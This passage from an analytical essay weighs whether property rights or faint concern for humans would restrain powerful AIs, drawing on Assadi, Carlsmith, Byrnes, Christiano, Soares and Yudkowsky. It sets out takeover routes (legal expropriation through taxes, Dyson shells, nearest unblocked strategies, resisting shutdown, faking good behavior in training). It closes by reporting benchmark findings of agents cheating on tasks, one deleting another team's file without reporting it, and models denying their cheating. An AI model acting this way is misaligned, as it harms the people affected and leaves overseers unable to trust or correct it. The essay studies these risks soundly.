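The Cherokee are a harder case. Thomas Jefferson wanted them to take up modern farming, which needs far less land, and to give up most of the rest. They adopted the farming and a government like the American one. Andrew Jackson's administration then broke its treaties with them and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was bad policy even on selfish grounds, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars with them became more costly.

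Those costs came from people outside the American property system. Assadi's argument predicts instead that owners inside it would begin to fear for their own land, but he gives no example of that. The Cherokee also lost their land after decades of treaties and adaptation, which counts against the hope that a shared legal system is enough. Assadi considers Jefferson's plan economically rational, but even that plan would have taken most of the Cherokee's land through what he calls a "semi-coerced sale".

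Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case of rational total expropriation. Rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost most of its technology. European settlers found no authority to negotiate with. They killed many Tasmanians in a short colonial war and moved the survivors to a penal colony, where they died out. Assadi stresses that the gap between the two peoples was enormous and that they had never lived under one system of property. He agrees that the gap between AIs and humans may eventually be as large, so his hope depends on AIs and humans having shared a legal system for a long time by then.

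### Taxes instead of theft

AIs could also take what humans own without breaking any law. Suppose they wrote the tax code and imposed a yearly charge on land and sunlight that was the same for every owner. An AI that used both productively could easily pay it, while people living on their savings would slowly go broke. If the charge took 5% a year more than human assets earned, it would halve them about every 14 years. The AIs would get most of V, and S would stay near zero because courts and titles would work as before.

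Salib and Goldstein discuss the reverse possibility, that human governments might tax AIs until their property rights were worthless. They note that few governments do this to foreign companies or to immigrants without citizenship, because they would lose the gains from dealing with them. By the same reasoning, humans would be safe from ruinous taxes only while AIs gained from dealing with them. Assadi could reply that AIs expecting to become obsolete would vote against a tax on idle wealth, and they might, unless the tax exempted retired AIs.

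It is also unclear who would enforce human property. Some people hope that shares in an AI company will entitle them to a piece of the galaxy. An AI that obeyed its developers would enforce whatever claims they chose to recognize. An AI devoted to everyone's welfare might redistribute all property, and an indifferent AI with no rivals would have no reason to honor the shares. Existing property rights could survive if developers trained AIs to obey the law and the AIs kept obeying it. But humans would then be relying on the AIs' values for protection, which does not answer claim (a).

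### How fast, and how many

Assadi concedes that his argument does not hold for a single AI that outgrows the whole economy. Such an AI would need no trading partners, and there would be no other AIs to alarm by seizing property, so it could take everything. His argument therefore requires a takeoff slow enough for many AIs to spend years owning property alongside humans. He puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly improve their own software, at only 5–10%.

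Assadi reaches this conclusion using a model by the researchers Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. In the model, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. When AIs do the research, better software also means more research, so each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and progress fizzles out if r is below 1. Estimates of r are very noisy. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has been above 1 in recent AI research. He then lowers the odds for a sudden explosion, because recent research had growing supplies of chips and data, while in an explosion the number of chips would be fixed and AIs would have to generate all their own data.

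He also expects a slow takeoff because AI abilities are so uneven. When he wrote, the best models could beat most professional programmers in competitions but couldn't fully replace a junior developer. That comparison is quickly becoming outdated. METR, which tests AI models mostly on software tasks, has found that the length of task they can complete, measured by how long skilled humans need, doubles within months.

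METR's results don't measure r, and they come from a period in which developers kept adding chips, so they don't refute Assadi's main reason for a low estimate. But they suggest that AIs will be able to do more and more of the research an explosion would need. Much AI research also resembles coding and optimization, where an AI can test its own work without collecting new facts about the world, so the shortage of data may matter less than he thinks. The bottom of his 5–10% range looks too low on this evidence, though METR's results don't show that an explosion is likely.

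For Assadi, the danger depends on the number of AIs as well as the speed of takeoff. In the interview, he says that twenty AIs taking off quickly, or one pulling ahead slowly, would be more dangerous than the gradual future with many AIs that he expects, but less dangerous than one AI pulling ahead quickly. He puts the risk of extinction or something comparable at 5–10% even if AIs get property rights, and at perhaps twice that if they don't. He says that a large part of the remaining risk comes from a single AI pulling ahead quickly, and that property rights can do nothing about that case.

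## The reply that an AI could respect humans without sharing all their values

Other critics can grant that self-interest won't restrain a far stronger AI. They dispute claim (b), that making an AI respect humans for its own sake is nearly as hard as aligning it fully. Their argument is about K, the AI's own concern for humans, in the rule V > T + C + S + K.

### Neighbors who love paperclips

Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy* (January 2024), separates two fears about paperclip maximizers. One is that they will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The other is that the maximizers' values will steer the future and nearly all its resources will go to something worthless.

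Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind, obey every law and fill their garages with boxes of paperclips. A liberal society has no more reason to object to them than to stamp collectors. Over the decades they grow richer and more numerous by honest means, until they are the most powerful group on Earth. Everyone else keeps a large and secure backyard, but most of the future becomes paperclips. Carlsmith would call that a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is very different from murder and theft.

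The sect shares few of its neighbors' deeper values and is still safe to live beside. Critics of claim (b) therefore have less to show, but the example doesn't give them a way to show it.

Carlsmith doesn't claim otherwise. Most of his essay advises humans not to kill or enslave AIs with different values, to help them when that requires little sacrifice, and perhaps to give them some say in the future. Yudkowsky thinks niceness is a peculiarity of humans, or at least of evolved creatures, that AIs won't have by default. Carlsmith answers "maybe so" and says he is asking a different question. He also doesn't expect many kinds of agents to converge on liberal ethics. His only prediction about AIs is that they and humans may have comparable power at some crucial stages, when tolerance would benefit both. The skeptics can accept that, since T and C would still be large.

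### Real scruples and imitated ones

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, partly agrees with both sides in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. He describes a "pure consequentialist" AI, which has preferences only about the state of the universe in the distant future and so keeps a promise only if that helps bring about the future it wants. Byrnes has the impression that Yudkowsky and Soares expect any sufficiently capable AI to be like this, and he disagrees. Humans invent technology and plan decades ahead, and many also want to keep their word and would still want to after thinking it over. He believes an AI could likewise combine such abilities with a desire to keep its word.

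But he then imagines a scrupulous AI competing with a pure consequentialist. The consequentialist can also earn a reputation for honesty when one is useful, but only it will betray others when it would gain by doing so and nobody can punish it. Other things being equal, the distant future will therefore look more like what the consequentialist wants, unless AIs can read each other's code and tell the two kinds apart.

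Byrnes gives several reasons why this could matter more among AIs than among humans, though he doesn't claim to know how decisive they are. A human who wants allies has to charm or pay them, while an AI can run more copies of itself, perhaps on chips captured from its rivals. Most people who seem cooperative really are, because of their innate social drives, and the few who lack those drives tend to be too impulsive to fake them for years. An AI could lack them and be very patient. Attack may also be easier than defense, because tiny machines that ignore boundaries could be much easier to build than either machines that respect boundaries or defenses against those that don't.

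Byrnes's human example is good evidence that a capable planner can have scruples, but weaker evidence that developers could build one, because humans get their social drives from their biology. In later work, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he takes those drives as a possible starting point for aligning a brain-like AI. He says that writing code that leads to good social motives is an unsolved problem.

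### What a trillionth would buy

Christiano relies only on an AI caring a little about humans, which is much weaker than having scruples. In 2023 he commented on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, which argues that wanting all kinds of minds to flourish is itself a human value, so an AI will have it only if someone works out how to instill it. Christiano did not dispute this, but he objected to the suggestion that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all for their atoms.

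Christiano argues that humans care slightly about what weak creatures want, even creatures that can do nothing for them. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to him about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, so he finds it strange to be so confident that an AI would spend a share more than a million times smaller than theirs.

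Yudkowsky has explained human kindness by listing about ten accidents of human history, such as people's need to trade favors and their use of empathy to understand each other. Christiano thinks such a long list supports his own view, because if many separate causes can each produce a little kindness, other minds will probably have some too. For example, AIs learn to imitate humans, and developers reward them for treating people well. He finds one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly stupid, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter, and this could remove its kindness. He thinks that would happen only if kindness were a real handicap in training.

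The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A trillionth of that is 380 terawatts, some 475 times the 800 gigawatts that human bodies run on, and could support everyone comfortably in artificial habitats. But it is only about 1/450 of the sunlight that falls on Earth, so an AI that would give up only a trillionth of the Sun's output for humans would not leave a gap in its Dyson shell. A billionth would cover the small moving gap twice over, but a millionth would still fall far short of the fixed ring. Christiano's view is roughly in line with these figures. He takes seriously the possibility that an AI would kill people but store their minds to run later if the share were a trillionth, though he doesn't think humans have to die if it were a billionth.

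The AI would have far more to give humans if it set aside a share of everything it will ever own. Soares estimates that one star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach, so a trillionth of the total would be a trillion star systems. But the AI would have to spare Earth at the start, when Earth might be most of what it had. So how much a faint concern for people protects them depends on whether the AI weighs them against its present needs or its whole future.

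Christiano disputes that death is nearly certain if an AI takes over, but he puts the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at about 50%, with rapid industrialization and conflict among the causes. In his view, an AI that cared a little about humans would still kill people if that helped it enough, just as humans who care a little about cows still kill them. He regards a takeover as a disaster even if everyone lives.

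### Kindness of the wrong kind

Soares calls this faint concern pseudokindness, because "kindness" suggests too much. He grants that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in exactly the right way, people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thinks there are many ways to "satisfy preferences", and that most would not leave people alive and well. An AI might grant wishes in a way that only the most careful people would survive. It might go by what people say they want, what their behavior suggests, or what they would want after long reflection. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up.

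He doubts that even humans are pseudokind. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that also taught the fish the meaning of friendship, he would choose that instead. Another commenter loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but would not mind a future without chickens.

Christiano replies that if ordinary people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated it, the people would try something else. People wouldn't need a complete theory of the creatures' welfare to avoid murdering them. Another commenter asked why anyone unsure how to help a group of aliens couldn't leave them alone. This seems a strong answer to Soares, and boundaries are most useful in this case. To fulfill people's preferences, an AI has to choose among many accounts of what they want, but it needs to know much less to stay out of their way.

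An AI that respects humans without sharing all their values still has to know what counts as staying out of their way. One critic of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that a tall building can take a neighbor's sunlight without touching the neighbor's land. A Dyson shell around the sun would take sunlight from everyone on Earth. An AI could build one and leave people to freeze without breaking a strict rule against entering their homes or directly harming their bodies. When a rule forbids one harmful plan, a capable optimizer looks for the most similar plan that the rule allows, which alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy problem.

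The exchange led Soares to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive and reshape them to suit itself. Another commenter suggested that if an AI picked up a trillionth part of human kindness, it might also pick up a trillionth part of the human enjoyment of power over others, or of an enemy's suffering. Christiano agreed that an AI might well want things for humans that they would hate, and said he was arguing only against the claim that it would be indifferent to them. In that case, K in the rule could be negative.

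Even concern of the right kind might not last. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expects an AI's idea of kindness to stop making sense to it as it becomes wiser and revises its concepts. People once made offerings to spirits they thought made plants grow, and their descendants stopped without feeling cruel. An AI might likewise decide that "the preferences of existing weak agents" was never a sensible thing to care about. Someone replied in the same thread that an AI with any kindness at the start would foresee this danger and steer its own development to avoid it.

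Competition among AIs is a smaller threat than it first appears, because after a thousand steps of growth, an AI that gave up a millionth of its resources at every step would be only 0.1% behind a rival that gave up nothing. But if the race made Earth uninhabitable, say by heating the oceans, keeping people alive would take far more than a millionth of the AI's resources.

### When an AI could win

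Yudkowsky would also deny that choosing a simpler goal helps much. He has said that the subtleties of morality are not the main difficulty. His example of an unsolved task is getting a powerful AI to copy a strawberry, cell by cell, without destroying the world as a side effect. If developers can't reliably give an AI any particular goal, it matters less that "respect boundaries" is simpler than the whole of human values.

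In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky explains why training might appear to succeed and then fail. Developers can train an AI only in conditions where its mistakes don't kill them, so its good behavior has to carry over to conditions where its mistakes could. An AI gets its first real chance to defeat its creators only when it is already strong enough to do so. Developers can simulate that situation with weaker systems, but he expects the resulting fixes to fail in a superintelligence.

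Yudkowsky expects an AI's capabilities to generalize to new situations much further than its alignment. If an AI has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. Nothing similar corrects a goal that matches the developers' wishes in every training case but differs from them elsewhere. He cites human evolution as evidence. Natural selection shaped people entirely for leaving descendants, yet they went on to reach the Moon and invent contraception.

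Yudkowsky's example of a norm that would break is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let humans correct it or switch it off. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist being switched off, since an AI sent to fetch coffee can't do so once it is off. MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would accept being switched off without trying to cause it. Yudkowsky compares training for corrigibility to teaching 222 + 222 = 555 to a system that has already learned arithmetic. The lesson might hold on familiar problems, but he thinks it would very probably fail on new ones.

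Respect for property would be the same kind of exception in an AI that cared only about outcomes. But a person who chooses not to rob a neighbor because they don't want to be a robber is not making an arithmetic mistake. Yudkowsky's comparison works only if capable minds tend toward pure consequentialism, which Byrnes denies. MIRI's failure to find a formula is some evidence for Yudkowsky, though a trained AI might have a stable disposition that nobody can express as a formula.

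Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence that training doesn't instill the goal it rewards. Christiano uses the same example to argue that training can still produce some kindness, since humans became kind to weak strangers while natural selection was rewarding something else. One species is too little evidence to estimate how often either happens.

Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025) answers Yudkowsky and Soares's book more directly. He wrote it shortly before joining the AI developer Anthropic. He accepts that AIs may have strange motives, and that a superintelligence pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals without limit would create a worthless world. But he thinks developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions and turns down chances to seize power, whatever else it wants. Its reasons could be quite alien, as long as they produced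 safe behavior in the dangerous situations it actually met. Similarly, image classifiers make mistakes no human would make, but many are still reliable enough to use.

Carlsmith also questions the comparison with evolution. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't make them want it. AIs learn what honesty and harmlessness mean from human text early in their training, so those concepts are more likely to shape their motives. This is a real difference, though an AI can understand honesty without caring about it.

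He concedes that the approach doesn't stop an AI from finding a harmful plan that its scruples allow, or from faking good behavior in training, and that developers would still have to get it right the first time it mattered. He calls relying on the scruples of strange, smarter-than-human AIs "extremely dangerous". He is hopeful mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help humans make the next generation safe. His argument is a good reason to doubt claim (b) for those AIs, but a much weaker one for a superintelligence.

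### The good employee

A more everyday version of the hope appeared in a reply to a LessWrong essay by Simon Lermen, who argues that property rights would not protect people from a superintelligence. One of the writers behind AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, replied that an AI might keep following its specification, the document in which a developer describes how its models should behave. The specification would contain roughly the instructions you would give a good remote worker: serve the users, obey the law and defer to the board. He thought superintelligence might arrive so soon after AIs that resemble good remote workers that there would be little time to replace this approach. Law and money could then survive because nobody had changed the AI's instructions.

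He offered this as one possible scenario and agreed that nobody would get anything from a misaligned AI. So he accepts claim (a) but doubts claim (b). Other commenters objected that developers wrote these documents for chatbots, and that an AI might follow one faithfully until it could actually take over. They also argued that current models can't have absorbed their specifications, because the models cheat on programming tasks. A defender answered that training sometimes rewards such cheating, so the models learn to make an exception for it.

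The AI security company Gray Swan now measures this cheating with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store committed a small act of expropriation by deleting a large file that another team was still using, and it filed no report.

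The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks with explicit limits, and every model cheated. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 9.1% to 14.1% for four of the models, over 475 runs each. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they did not consistently admit it, and they called it wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI thinks that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape this behavior and that raw capability alone doesn't explain it.

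These results suggest that developers can influence whether an AI keeps rules. Recent models had rates as different as 0.8% and 62.8%, so training choices probably matter a great deal, and one of the most capable models had the lowest rate. The results also count against assuming that models keep rules by default.

These tests tell us much less about an AI that could overpower everyone. None of the tested agents could have escaped human control by deleting a file. Bostrom's pi-calculating AI would score as well as one with real scruples, and might score better than an honest but careless one. A low score is evidence that an AI shows restraint while humans still hold power, which the skeptics also predict.

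Even a perfect score would not rule out rare failures. If an agent never cheated in a thousand independent runs, its true cheating rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an AI with a thousand separate opportunities to seize power would have about a 95% chance of taking at least one.
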